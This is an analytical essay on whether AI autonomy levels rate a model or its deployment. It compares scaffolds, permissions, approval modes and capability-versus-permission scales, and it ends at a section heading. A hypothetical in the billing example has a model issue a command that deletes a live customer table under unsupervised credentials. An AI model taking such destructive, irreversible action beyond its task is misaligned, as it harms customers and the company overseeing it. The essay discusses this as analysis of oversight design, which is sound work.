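# Does an AI Autonomy Level Describe the Model or Its Deployment?

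## What is being rated: model, scaffold, permissions and oversight

An autonomy level is a step on a graded scale of how far an AI system works without human involvement. Researchers use these levels to chart progress, companies use them to decide which safeguards a product needs, and many people speak more loosely of "highly autonomous models". Each use requires a definite thing to rate, and with current AI it is not obvious what that thing is. Systems that write code or run errands online combine a trained language model with ordinary software, and a company can rewrite the software or change which accounts the system can use without altering the model.

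Such a combination is usually called an "AI agent", but *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of the research, found that the term has no settled meaning. It compares definitions from two companies. OpenAI's, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", concerns what the user no longer has to do. Anthropic defines an agent by who steers the process, as a system whose language model directs its own steps and tool use.

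Suppose a company's nightly billing export has begun to fail, and the company uses a model to find out why. It could use the model in four ways, with the same trained weights in each.

- (A) A chat window without tools. An employee pastes in the code and the error message. The model returns an explanation and a suggested fix, which the employee copies across by hand.
- (B) A code editor where a person approves every change. The software can open the company's files and draft edits from the model's output, but no change takes effect until the employee accepts it.
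- (C) An unattended overnight run on an isolated test machine. Software runs the model from evening to morning on a copy of the code, with invented customer records, and nobody approves or watches anything.
- (D) The same run with live company credentials. The passwords and keys now open the real billing database and the servers that customers use.

Someone who rates this model's autonomy as "low in A, high in D" is rating something besides the model, since the model is the same in both. Someone who gives a single number should explain to the company what that number means for A, where nothing happens unless an employee does it.

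### The parts of an agent

The model is the trained network alone. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an engineer's account of how OpenAI's coding agent Codex works, explains that software turns a prompt into tokens, which are numbers that stand for pieces of text. The model then produces new tokens, and software turns those back into text. Codex sends the conversation with each request, so the software keeps the record of what the agent has already tried overnight. All of this is the same in A and D.

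The scaffold is the software that runs the model in a loop and supplies its tools, memory and prompts. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's AI Safety Institute, reserves "harness" for the software that runs the loop and "scaffold" for the extra tools, memory and planning modules. Anthropic uses "harness" for the whole layer: "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it." Below, "scaffold" means the whole layer. In A, the scaffold does little more than pass messages back and forth. Without tools the model can only respond with text, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, and Reid and colleagues would not count A as an agent because it has no loop in which the system acts and observes the result. B, C and D all have that loop, and their scaffolds may even be identical, because Claude Code uses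 the same loop and tools wherever a person runs it.

A model can take in only so much text at once, so when a conversation approaches that limit, the scaffold replaces it with a shorter version. This matters more in the overnight runs than in the editor. Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost, so an employee who types "leave the customer table alone" at six in the evening cannot assume that the model still has that instruction at three in the morning. Anthropic advises users to put lasting rules in a file that the software loads at the start of each session.

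Permissions are the tools, accounts, data and systems that the model may use in a given set-up. OpenAI's Codex documentation separates them from approvals. The "sandbox mode" sets what the agent can technically do when it executes commands, such as where it can write files and whether it can reach the network, while the "approval policy" sets when it has to stop for a decision. Set-up C gives the system free use of one test machine, and D adds the company's keys. A company can move from C to D without noticing, because the Codex sandbox covers only the command-line tool that Codex provides. As Bolin notes, tools that a user connects from outside servers have to enforce their own limits. If someone has connected the test machine to the live database through such a tool, the company is running D for that connection while believing that it runs C.

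Oversight arrangements are the points at which people approve, watch, interrupt or review what the system does. Claude Code's Manual mode, which asks a person for approval before file edits and shell commands, corresponds to set-up B. Other modes stop for approval less often. In Auto mode, a classifier (a separate automated check) reviews most actions and blocks risky ones instead of asking the user. Auto is the built-in default for interactive terminal sessions in recent versions. OpenAI likewise lets Codex users send eligible approval requests to a reviewer agent, so an approval step may not involve a person. Users can also switch modes during a session with a keyboard shortcut, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, so a deployment that starts as set-up B may not remain one.

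Finally, the environment is whatever the tools act on. It accounts for most of the difference in stakes between C and D. Claude Code saves a copy of a file before editing it so that the user can restore it, but Anthropic states that actions on remote databases and live deployments can't be undone this way. Anthropic also offers a mode that skips permission prompts, and tells users to keep it for isolated environments "where Claude Code can't cause damage". Under this advice, C can run without a person because its environment is isolated, but D runs without a person in an environment that is not.

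A deployment is a model in actual use, together with its scaffold, permissions, oversight arrangements and environment. A, B, C and D are four deployments of one model.

### One turn of the loop

Here is how the parts work together in the billing case, from the employee's request to the first result.

1. The scaffold assembles a prompt. In Codex this includes general instructions, a list of the available tools, a description of the sandbox and of when to seek approval, the current folder and, at the end, the employee's request.
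2. The model proposes an action. Its output is either a final answer or a tool call, which is a piece of text in a fixed format that names a tool and what to do with it: run the billing tests, say. Nothing outside the model has changed yet.
3. The scaffold checks the call against the permissions in force. In the kit that Anthropic supplies to developers, much depends on the active mode. The mode that skips prompts approves nearly every call that gets this far, while "accept edits" approves file operations.
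4. If the rules do not settle the matter, the scaffold may put the call to a person, who can refuse it. Depending on the set-up, a classifier or reviewer agent may decide instead. In a mode that never prompts, a call that needs a person's approval simply fails.
5. The tool runs, inside the sandbox or outside it, and produces some output, perhaps a report that one test has failed.
6. The scaffold appends that output to the prompt and queries the model again.

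The cycle repeats until the model produces a message with no tool call, and control then returns to the employee. Bolin observes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before that point, which is how a single evening request can keep it running all night.

Suppose that at step 2 the model produces a command that deletes the billing table and rebuilds it from a backup. In A, the command appears on the screen as text, and the employee can ignore it. In B, the command needs the employee's approval, and the employee refuses. In C, it destroys invented records on a machine the company was going to wipe anyway. In D, it deletes real customers' records, and if the backup turns out to be stale, no saved copy of a file will bring them back. The model does the same thing in all four cases, and the outcomes differ because of steps 3 to 5, which the model does not run.

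That picture is a little too simple, because the set-up also affects the model through step 1. Codex describes the sandbox and the approval rules in the prompt, and adds a new description if the user changes the approval mode mid-conversation. The model's input therefore differs between B, C and D, and its output may differ too. The model can also end with a question to the user, handing back the decision even where no rule in the scaffold requires it. One model might propose the deletion in C and stop to ask in D, whereas another might propose it in both. Behavior therefore depends on both the weights and the software around them.

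### Where graded scales come from

Sheridan and Verplank (1978) presented a ten-level scale of automation in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of how an operator's control of a remote underwater vehicle depends on the degree of automation and the demands of the task. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, trace a line from that scale to the levels of driving automation in the standard SAE J3016, and from there to AI. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, cite the driving levels as the precedent for their own AI scales. The older scales rated a whole machine at a known task, such as an underwater vehicle with its arm, computer and operator, or a car on the road, though the driving standard ties a level to the driving feature in use rather than to the car. Nobody had much reason to rate the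 control program by itself, because it stayed in one machine, but the same language model can be used in a chat window and also be given access to a database.

### Three candidate answers

One answer, which ordinary talk assumes, is that the level belongs to the model. This assumption has a factual basis. Reid and colleagues note that a harness and scaffold are not enough to make a competent agent, and they attribute much of the recent improvement to how developers train models, for instance with reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check. A weak model in D might run until morning without ever reaching the database. Lassiter and Bent define autonomy as an agent's capacity to operate without external guidance, which partly supports this answer, although an agent in their sense already includes more than a model. But the answer does not fit A, where the model has that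 capacity and the employee still does everything.

The level could instead describe the deployment. Liu and colleagues have assessors rate each agent that an organization builds. For autonomy, they borrow five levels from Feng and colleagues, who define them by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An operator directs everything, and an observer can only monitor. On that scale A sits at or near the bottom, and C and D both sit at the top. The definitions do not mention how capable the model is. Liu and colleagues score the agent's authority to act, its reach into other systems and the reversibility of its actions on separate dimensions, where C and D get very different scores. Yet their rules place every agent at the observer level in the highest risk tier, whatever damage it could do, so a run on invented records in a disposable machine lands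 in the same tier as a run on the live billing system.

The remaining answer is that the level describes a relation between the model and its deployment. Morris and colleagues come closest to this view. Their six levels run from no AI, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to AI as an agent. Their examples are uses rather than models, such as relying on a language model to summarize documents, which counts as AI as a consultant. They hold that greater capability "unlocks" the higher levels but does not determine which one a designer or user picks, so what people let a model do may differ from what it could do. A level then describes a way of working that needs both a good enough model and a set-up that allows it. A developer could not state such a level on a model's data sheet, because it depends partly on the customer's choices.

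Two changes to the billing case show how these answers differ. Moving the same model from B to D raises the level if it belongs to the deployment, but not if it belongs to the model. If D instead stays the same except for a much weaker model, anyone who rates models has to lower the level. Anyone who rates the user's role has no reason to, because the employee is still at home asleep. If the level is a relation, either change can affect it.

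## Being able to work unaided and being allowed to

The word "autonomy" has two ordinary meanings, and much of the disagreement over what a level describes comes from switching between them. Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) distinguish the two in *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”*, an essay on how people work with machines. Self-sufficiency is the ability to take care of oneself, as when French speakers call a person who can live alone *autonome*. Self-directedness is freedom from outside control, as with an autonomous region of a country. In the billing case, self-sufficiency is whether the system can find and fix the fault without help, and self-directedness is whether it can make changes without anyone's approval.

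Being able to work unaided doesn't guarantee being allowed to, or the reverse. Bradshaw and colleagues give the early Mars rovers as an example of capable machines under tight control. NASA did not fully trust the rovers to act autonomously, and a failure would have been very costly, so a sizeable team of engineers micromanaged them. The essay calls this under-reliance, where a machine is competent to act but human practice or policy prevents it. The opposite error is over-trust, where people let a machine operate too freely in a situation beyond its capabilities. A strong model in set-up B that waits all weekend for someone to accept a one-line fix may be a case of under-reliance. A weak model in D, with live credentials and nobody watching, is a case of over-trust.

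A machine can be fully autonomous in one sense and, at the same time, not autonomous at all in the other. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, adapt the sixth of Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels. At a person's request, the machine finds the options, selects one, informs the person in time to stop it, and acts. On a ten-point scale, level six looks like semi-autonomy, but the number doesn't show how autonomous the machine is in either sense. The machine is fully autonomous in self-sufficiency, because it can do all the task work, but has no autonomy in self-directedness, because its work is completely subject to the person's direction and initiative.

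### Why one scale does not hold both

Both groups of researchers reject a single ordered scale, and they give several reasons besides this one. The order of the steps is also doubtful. A machine that only fetches options seems less autonomous than one that picks among them, but Johnson and colleagues ask who holds the power if the machine filters the options first and the person has no other way to find out what they were.

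The rating also depends on how broadly one defines the task. Some vehicles in the DARPA Urban Challenge, a contest for driverless vehicles, could follow a road but could not deal with traffic, so they were semi-autonomous on the contest course but fully autonomous on an empty road. Johnson and colleagues conclude that virtually any machine counts as fully autonomous if its task is defined narrowly enough, and that autonomy is a relationship between a machine and a task in a given situation. Bradshaw and colleagues make the same point with a thermostat. Within its small job, it rates very high on both being able to work unaided and being allowed to, at least until it becomes miscalibrated.

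They also report that a Defense Science Board task force, in its 2012 report on autonomy in US defense systems, recommended that the Department of Defense abandon the debate over definitions of levels. One reason was that a mission consists of many functions, often running at once, and the division of work between person and computer can differ for each function and change over time. The recommendation is expert judgment about military systems, made before anyone built agents on language models, and it was aimed mainly at the use of levels as a roadmap for development. It does not show that a scale is useless if it rates only one sense of autonomy, as some recent scales for AI agents try to do.

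*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) defines autonomy more strictly. Under its definition, an agent is autonomous only when nobody retains authority over what it pursues, and it is delegated if its owner can revoke or override its goals. By that test the overnight run in D is not autonomous, because the company can cancel the job and withdraw the keys, even if everyone who could do so is asleep. The definition may be useful for deciding who is accountable for an agent's acts, but it classifies all four set-ups the same way, so it cannot help anyone choose between them.

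For AI agents, it is better to use three separate terms. Granted independence is how far a deployment lets the system act without human involvement. It is low in B and high in C and D, whichever model the company uses, and it corresponds closely to self-directedness. The capability ceiling is the most a model can do without human help, at a stated success rate, in the best available scaffold. It differs from the related idea of self-sufficiency, which belongs to a whole machine in a particular situation, and a model in a poor scaffold may achieve much less than its ceiling. Exercised independence is how far the system actually acts without human involvement during use. For example, a system allowed to run all night may stop after ten minutes to ask a question.

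### The separability argument

The case for treating autonomy as something other than capability has a simple form:

1. An autonomy level describes how far an agent operates without its user's involvement.
2. A developer can change the user's involvement while keeping the same model, tools and environment.
3. So the same model can operate at several levels, and its capability does not determine which.

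In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without user involvement, which is close to step 1. They support step 2 with an example of one agent that can browse the web, run code and write documents. At every level, it is asked to help the user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since ChatGPT's release. At the lowest level, the user plans and does the research, while the agent suggests search queries and code completions. At a middle level, the agent drafts a plan, which the user can comment on but not edit directly. At the highest level, the agent turns the request into a finished report with figures, and the user can only read activity logs or press an emergency off-switch.

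This example is a sketch, not an experiment, but step 2 is only the claim that such changes are possible. Claude Code's approval modes already allow them.

Morris and colleagues write that capability "unlocks" autonomy levels, meaning that a level of capability makes it possible or likely that a way of working will be "successfully deployed and adopted". Their table lists "possible" and "likely" separately. Using AI as a consultant, for instance, is possible with a narrow system that matches the median skilled adult, and likely with an expert-level narrow system or a general system as capable as ChatGPT was in 2023.

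"Unlocked" is therefore a forecast of success. A company can still deploy a system at a level that the table counts as locked, though Morris and colleagues would predict that the deployment is unlikely to work well or catch on. They also don't think people should always use the highest level available. They expect that even when fully self-driving cars are common, some people will want cars without automation for teaching new drivers, for pleasure, or for weather in which the sensors fail.

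A critic could reject step 1 by defining autonomy as the capacity to work without guidance, whether or not anyone lets the agent use it. On that view, Feng and colleagues' agent is equally autonomous at all five levels but does not use its capacity at the lower ones. No example can refute this, because it is a choice of definition. But usage in robotics favors step 1. *Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human Robot Interaction* gives the field's predominant definition of autonomy as the degree to which a robot operates without continuous supervision or intervention.

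Lassiter and Bent find, however, that most evaluations of agent autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. Even the test that Feng and colleagues propose measures the least user involvement an agent needs to reach a pass mark, which is closer to self-sufficiency than to the design decision in their definition. So researchers often define autonomy in one sense and measure it in the other. But this dispute over the word doesn't affect step 2. Something changes between B and D while the model stays the same, and anyone who reserves "autonomy" for the capacity needs another name for what changes.

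The other weak point is that step 2 may hold less constant than it appears to. A developer who wants an agent to stop consulting its user would normally rewrite its instructions or change the approval rules in the scaffold. As the billing case showed, that can change the model's input as well. Feng and colleagues list prompts, along with the model and tools, among the specifications that define an agent's capabilities. They also observe that users can make the result worse if the material is too complex for them to follow. An agent's results may therefore differ somewhat between levels. The argument survives, since it needs only the same weights, tools and environment. It does not support the stronger claim that an agent performs equally well at every level, and a developer should not assume that test results from one level carry over to another.

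### Autonomy and agency

Two deployments can give a system the same independence and still differ greatly in what it can affect. Feng and colleagues call the latter "agency" and define it as the capacity to form an intention for an action and carry it out. In practice, an agent's tools limit its agency.

Feng and colleagues give two examples. One agent can only call a calculator, but it runs continuously in the background of an application and processes large volumes of calculations without supervision. It has low agency and high autonomy. The other has many tools but keeps asking its user for feedback to choose the best next actions. It has higher agency and lower autonomy. The calculator agent also helps to illustrate their point that a not very capable agent can behave autonomously on simple, well-scoped tasks.

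*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) gives agency its own five-step scale, intended for public bodies and other regulated users. At the lowest step, a model reasons only over the text it receives. The next three steps add safe local tools, read-only access to outside sources, and changes that people can easily undo. The top step adds actions that are hard to undo, such as payments or final submissions. Set-up C sits near the bottom of this scale, because the system works only on an isolated copy, and D sits at the top. C and D therefore differ in agency but have the same autonomy, while B and D differ mainly in who has to approve what.

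Safin and Balta also argue that whether an action can be reversed depends on the action itself, not on who authorized it. If an employee approves a command that deletes the live billing table, the records are as hard to recover as if no one had approved it. Approval gives someone a chance to catch a mistake beforehand but doesn't help repair one that gets through.

They object, however, to treating the two quantities as independent. When a system works with little human involvement, people have fewer chances to correct its errors, so it can be reliable only if its reach is narrow enough for the model to handle alone. Legal duties of human oversight also favor a narrower reach for such systems. One of the paper's examples, an agent that continuously scans new legislation and posts briefings to an internal dashboard, is viable because it cannot alter any official record. The paper describes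 another, an agent that carries out an entire procurement process and writes to authoritative records at every step, as "the theoretical high-value target", and it faces the highest barriers to practical deployment.

This is a good argument about which combinations are wise, and it rests on reasoning and two worked examples from the public sector. The curves in their diagram are a sketch, and they say they assume no formal relationship. The two quantities can still move separately. The company in the billing case reaches the dangerous combination as soon as someone pastes live keys into the overnight run. The advice to narrow an agent's access when people supervise it less also makes sense only for someone who can adjust the two settings one at a time.

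### Separate scales for capability and permission

In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) at ExxonMobil build this separation into a procedure for approving AI projects. They start from the fact that an employee may be fully able to do a task alone and still need approval first. They give each system two ratings: an Autonomous Capability Level, C1 to C5, for what it can do, and an Allowed Autonomy Level, A1 to A5, for what the organization authorizes it to do in deployment.

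| Level | Capability: what the system can do | Allowed autonomy: what the organization lets it do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognize patterns and return results when called | Carry out a bounded task each time a person invokes it |
| 2 | Reason well enough to help people decide | Give advice, while people carry everything out |
| 3 | Plan, call tools and complete tasks that people define | Carry out multi-step work under supervision, with approval, a way to undo steps or some other safeguard |
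| 4 | Plan and complete an open-ended workflow from a goal | Pursue a goal within fixed constraints, with nobody approving single steps |
| 5 | Run an entire operation, monitoring it and adapting | Make and execute decisions under policies that people set beforehand |

Reviewers first assess capability, which limits the allowed levels they may consider. They then ask whether the risk is acceptable, considering how reversible the actions are and who is accountable. If the risk is unacceptable, they consider a lower level. If it is unacceptable even at A1, the system goes back for redesign.

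One deployed system finds and repairs gaps in a data platform that carries live readings from drilling sensors. Zheng and colleagues rate it C4 because, when asked to "find and fix data gaps", it detects, diagnoses and repairs them. They limit it to A3 because a badly run job to reload missing data can corrupt downstream systems. A second deployed system helps engineers review about 20,000 unstructured field reports a year. They rate it C3 but allow it only to advise, at A2, because interpreting the reports takes engineering judgment and a wrong equipment size cannot be undone once the equipment is down the well.

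The organization could change either system's allowed level without reassessing its capability. Zheng and colleagues say that the data system could also run at A2 until its operators gain confidence, and go back to that level if conditions change.

### Is the tie between the scales a fact or a rule?

The "Highest AAL" column in the capability table pairs C1 with A1, C2 with A2, and so on up to C5 with A5. According to the text, capability limits which allowed levels are feasible. "Feasible" suggests a fact about the system, and for the lowest step this is roughly right. A model that only labels images and has no way to act cannot run an open-ended workflow, whatever an organization permits.

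At higher levels, the pairing is a rule that a company can break. A C3 system can complete tasks that people define but cannot reliably plan from an open-ended goal. A company can still give it such a goal and live credentials, remove every approval step and leave it unsupervised. The system will then take actions, some of them irreversible, and do the job badly. No technical limit prevents this, and the company has ignored the advice against permitting it.

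Readers can mistake the table for fact because the A levels combine how an agent is deployed with what it can do. A4 requires that nobody approve individual steps, which any company can arrange, and that the agent carry out open-ended workflows, which only a capable agent can do. A reviewer who takes the column as fact may conclude that a C3 system cannot be running at A4 anywhere in the company, and so never check whether one is.

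Zheng and colleagues also write that a less capable system may have greater freedom within a tightly constrained scope. Perhaps they mean only that a C3 system at A3 has more freedom than a C4 system held at A2, which fits the column. If they mean that a system may exceed its paired level when its task is small enough, the column has exceptions. The calculator agent is a reason to think it should have some. That agent is unsupervised, as at A5, but its task is as local as any at A1. No single A level fits it because supervision loosens and scope widens together as the levels rise, a long-standing problem with single scales. The order of the levels is also questionable, since an agent at A1, as described, may carry out a task, while an agent at A2 may only advise.

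*AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for organizations that deploy agents, separates ability from permission more strictly. It requires demonstrated technical support, permission under law, contract and internal policy, and an accountable decision to accept the remaining risk. Meeting one of these conditions does not establish the others. A capability rating bears only on the technical condition, so even the highest rating is not enough to authorize a deployment.

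### What the capability scale rates

Zheng and colleagues state that reviewers should use C1 to C5 to rate the composed system, though their description of the capabilities as "inherent" could suggest that the levels rate the model. In the data platform, each specialist agent is at C3, and the system reaches C4 because a supervising agent breaks a goal into parts and coordinates the specialists.

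Some of the ratings even reflect restrictions the developers chose. The field-report system misses C4 because its supervisor follows an established workflow and sends each query to one specialist instead of making its own plan. The data system falls short of C5 partly because its developers keep the reasoning chains short, usually three or four steps, because they consider language models unreliable over longer ones. These restrictions are sensible, but other developers could put the same model into a more ambitious scaffold and receive a higher C rating, so the scale does not measure a capability ceiling. This may not matter to a reviewer who must approve a finished product, but a buyer cannot learn from the rating what the model alone can do.

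The slogan "Capability is invariant; authorization is context-dependent" also needs to be read with care. It comes from *ARC* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a company's proposal for governing robots that has not yet been peer reviewed. *ARC* grants permission to one robot for one class of task at one site. The same robot may therefore hold a higher level in a warehouse than in a care home, because its permission differs between the two sites.

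Yet under the scheme, evidence from an institution also cannot support a grant in a private household. That rule would be hard to explain if the robot were known to be equally capable in both places. Perhaps it is equally capable and the evidence merely falls short of showing it, but the simpler explanation is Bradshaw and colleagues' point that self-sufficiency is always relative to a situation. A machine that does well in a hospital corridor may do badly in somebody's kitchen. Its hardware stays the same when it moves, as does its software if nobody updates it, but what it can accomplish with them may change.

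### Is unsupervised incompetence autonomy at all?

A critic may object that it is neglect for a company to leave an incapable system running overnight with nobody in charge, and that doing so doesn't make the system autonomous, any more than leaving a toddler home alone makes the child independent.

The critic is right about self-sufficiency, and nobody should describe such a system as able to work alone. But the charge of neglect assumes that the system was running with nobody in control, which is what we record as granted independence. Recording this separately is useful in practice. If a level required competence as well as freedom, replacing the model in D with a much weaker one would lower the level, even though the system would still have unsupervised access to the live database and a botched repair would be more likely.

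Whether it is negligent to let a model work alone depends on what could go wrong and what precautions people took, and can't be judged just from the model's skill and freedom. The weak model in set-up C works on invented records in a disposable machine, so it does no harm, and running it may be a reasonable way to find out how weak it is. Running a strong model in set-up D may be negligent if the company never checked its backups.

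The objection does expose a problem with loose talk about autonomy. An agent that repeats the same failing command until morning has run without human involvement, but it would be strange to say that it did the job autonomously. That would mean both that the work got done and that nobody helped, and anyone who says it should have evidence for both.

### Do some levels require abilities?

A stronger objection is that some autonomy levels require certain abilities. Morris and colleagues think that AI may work well as a collaborator, an expert or an agent only if it has skills such as learning when to ask a human for help. They take their top level to imply a system that acts in an aligned fashion without continuous oversight and knows when to consult people. If so, a company cannot put a weak model at that level just by ceasing to supervise it.

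Against that particular scale the objection succeeds. It also supports reading the scale's levels as relations between a model and its deployment.

For other scales, the answer depends on who decides when the system stops. Safin and Balta distinguish two ways of bringing a person in. A checkpoint is a pause that the workflow forces at a fixed step, however confident the agent is, so it requires no judgment from the model. Escalation is a pause that the agent initiates, for example because the input is ambiguous or the case is outside its scope. This depends on the model's judgment, and Safin and Balta warn that an agent that escalates too often or too vaguely wears down its users' trust.

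Feng and colleagues' middle levels depend on the agent's judgment about when to consult its user. They leave open, among other questions, when an agent should do so and how it can reliably know which actions are consequential enough to need approval. Their top level doesn't require this judgment, because the agent has no way to involve the user, so on this one point it demands less of a model than the levels below it. A company that cannot trust a model to know when to ask can run it with fixed checkpoints or accept the risk of never being asked.

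A model's ability to ask at the right moment matters only where the deployment lets the model decide whether to ask. In set-up B, that ability makes little difference to the safety of the billing code, since every edit goes to the employee anyway. In set-up D, which has no approval rule, it can determine whether anyone hears about the deletion before it happens.

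## What an autonomy rating of a bare model could mean

Someone who calls a model "highly autonomous" is rating the trained network alone. That rating could mean at least five different things, which notation helps to separate.

I(m, s, p, o, e) denotes the exercised independence of a system that runs model m in scaffold s, with permissions p, under oversight arrangements o, in environment e. In the billing case, set-ups B and D share m and may share s, but they differ in p, o and e. The notation only lists what I depends on and doesn't imply that the five factors act separately. In Codex, for example, changing o also changes the prompt.

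Unless stated otherwise, I is the length of the tasks, measured by how long they take a skilled human, that the system completes correctly half the time without human intervention. Hours without intervention would be the simplest measure, but an agent could then score highly by repeating a failing command. I is narrower than the ordinary idea of independence because it counts only success. In set-up B it is close to zero for every model, since the employee steps in at each edit.

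### Reading 1: a category mistake

A category mistake applies a word to a kind of thing it cannot describe, as when someone asks what a song weighs. On this reading, "model m is highly autonomous" is such a mistake. The quantity I has a value only when all five of its places are filled, and a bare model fills one. There is also nothing to measure, because weights on a disk take no actions, with or without human involvement.

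*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* offers some theoretical support. It argues that agency depends on how a model, memory, tools and planning are organized over time, because a system can have all of these and still not behave as an agent. If so, a bare model is even further from being an agent. But the paper reports no empirical results, and its argument is about agency, which requires more than the ability to do a task.

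The premise of reading 1 is true. Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Apollo Research, 2023), similarly observe that a trained system in cold storage cannot behave as a chatbot until somebody loads and runs it. Yet they also hold that it is capable of behaving as one, in a sense they define. So the conclusion of reading 1 follows only if a thing that does nothing by itself can't have properties that concern what it would do.

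A glass on a shelf is fragile even if nothing ever hits it and it never breaks. Philosophers call such properties dispositions. The simplest analysis, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) states it, is that an object is disposed to do something in a certain condition if and only if it would do it if that condition held. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports an account of machine capabilities with the same form, in which a system has a capability to do X if and only if it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried".

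The simple analysis is probably wrong. A glass in protective packing would survive a blow but still seems fragile. *Finkish Dispositions* (Lewis 1997) gives another counterexample, in which a sorcerer likes a glass and has resolved to cast a spell the moment anything strikes it, so that it stops being fragile before it can break. The glass would not break if struck, but Lewis still calls it fragile because it is an exact duplicate of the unprotected glasses from the same production line. On his account, the glass has some property of its own that would join with the blow to cause breaking if the glass kept that property for long enough.

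A trained model fits this pattern well. The weights are like the glass's inner structure, and a scaffold with suitable tools is like the blow. The approval step in set-up B is like the packing, because it stops the model from finishing the repair alone but leaves the weights unchanged. Weights do nothing by themselves, but this does not show that they cannot be rated, just as a glass can be fragile while it sits undisturbed on a shelf.

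Philosophers disagree about whether a glass packed to protect it is still disposed to break when struck. Choi and Gundersen, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, hold that it is disposed only to break when struck without packing. The disagreement makes little difference for models. Whether the model in B has a hidden ability to work alone or an ability to work alone once the approval step is removed, an evaluator has to remove that step to test for it.

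### What the glass rescues

The argument from dispositions defeats reading 1 as a general claim, but it doesn't follow that "highly autonomous" is a good description of a bare model. Lewis's principle provides a test: two things that are exact duplicates in themselves and governed by the same laws of nature have the same dispositions. So if one copy of the weights runs in B and another in D, any disposition of the weights must be the same for both copies.

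Capability passes this test. If the copy in D could complete an eight-hour task in a good scaffold without help, so could the copy in B, even though it never gets the chance. A tendency to stop and ask under stated conditions also passes. Granted independence fails, because the copy in D is free to act overnight and the copy in B is not. The glass comparison therefore supports attributing capability and tendencies to the model itself, but not autonomy in the sense of freedom from human control.

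A critic could reply that some dispositions depend on things outside the object. McKitrick's doctoral thesis, *The metaphysics of dispositions*, argues that vulnerability is one of these, since a thing can stop being vulnerable without changing itself, for instance when somebody builds a fortress around it. The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker gives the example of a key that can open his front door until he has the lock replaced. Perhaps autonomy in D is likewise a disposition that a model can lose without changing itself.

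Philosophers still dispute whether any dispositions are extrinsic. Seungbae Park rejects both McKitrick's definition of extrinsic dispositions and her examples, and he lists Lewis among those who think that all dispositions are intrinsic. On either view, a developer could not state a model's granted independence before knowing what the customer will do. If Lewis and Park are right, granted independence is not a disposition of the model at all. If McKitrick is right, it may be one, but the model gains or loses it whenever a customer changes the permissions.

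The comparison with glass has a bigger weakness, which is that no scaffold, task or set of permissions is standard for language models in the way an ordinary knock is for glass. People say "fragile" without naming the blow because they roughly agree on what sort of blow they mean, though it isn't clear whether twisting or shaking should count. Anyone who calls a model autonomous has to say under which conditions, and the other four readings differ mainly in how they do so.

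### Reading 2: the capability ceiling

On this reading the rating is the model's capability ceiling, which in the notation is:

C(m) = the maximum, over all scaffolds s, of I(m, s, p\*, o\*, e\*)

Here p\* is every tool the tasks need, o\* is an arrangement in which nobody helps or approves anything, and e\* is a fixed set of test tasks. The ceiling is closer to what philosophers call a "can" statement than to a prediction. It means that the model would succeed in at least one scaffold, however common or rare such scaffolds are.

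Sharkey and colleagues describe three related notions, and it is easy to mistake one of them for the ceiling. All three depend on affordances, their term for the resources and opportunities in a system's surroundings that let it affect the world, such as internet access.

| Kind of capability | What it covers | In set-up C of the billing case |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | Everything the system could do, given any hypothetical set of affordances | Repairing the live export, though it has no route to it |
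| Contextual | What it could do right now with the affordances it has | Repairing the copy on the test machine |
| Reachable | Its contextual capabilities, plus what it could do with affordances it could obtain from where it is | Changing live records, if someone has left a working password on the machine |

Their example of a reachable capability is arithmetic. A system such as GPT-4 may be unable to add two six-digit numbers, but if it can browse the web, it can find a calculator.

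Absolute capability resembles the ceiling in that neither depends on what a particular deployment allows. But Sharkey and colleagues ascribe all three kinds of capability to AI systems, which in their usage include the system prompt and any database the model uses. A bare model is a system with neither. The same weights with a different prompt therefore make a different system, whose absolute capabilities may also differ. They give the example of a model that has no skill at cyberattacks until someone puts the manual for an attack tool into its prompt.

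They also split what this report calls the scaffold into two categories. Prompts that guide the model are part of the system and shape its capabilities, while the program that passes outputs from one model to another counts as an affordance. So none of their terms means the same as "capability ceiling". The nearest equivalent is the absolute capability of the best system anyone has built on a given set of weights, with a stated success rate added. A model's ceiling can therefore rise without any change to its weights if somebody writes a better scaffold.

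#### Which scaffolds count

The maximum makes sense only with some limit on the scaffolds. Suppose a developer writes one that contains a finished program for repairing billing exports and runs it regardless of what the model produces. Every model in that scaffold completes the billing task, even one that outputs nonsense. In a similar case from the philosophy of dispositions, a Styrofoam dish isn't fragile but breaks whenever it is struck, because someone who hates Styrofoam hears the sound and tears it apart.

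The manual in the prompt is a harder case, because the model has to read and apply it. A reasonable rule would allow scaffolds written for the model but exclude any that are written for the particular test tasks or that call a second, stronger model. This rule is a convention, and evaluators who choose a different one will report different ceilings for the same weights.

The ceiling also has to exclude human help, but some capability measures count it. Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz, in *Autonomy Reconsidered*, define a robot's level of autonomy by the set of ways it can reach its goal within a time limit. If a partner tells the robot something it cannot sense, or pushes an obstacle out of its way, that set grows and the robot's level rises. This is a sensible measure of what a team can achieve, but it allows a robot to become more autonomous by relying on somebody else. The paper measures reliance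 separately, using "fulfillment," the share of the robot's possible courses of behavior that succeed without help.

#### Why testing gives only a lower bound

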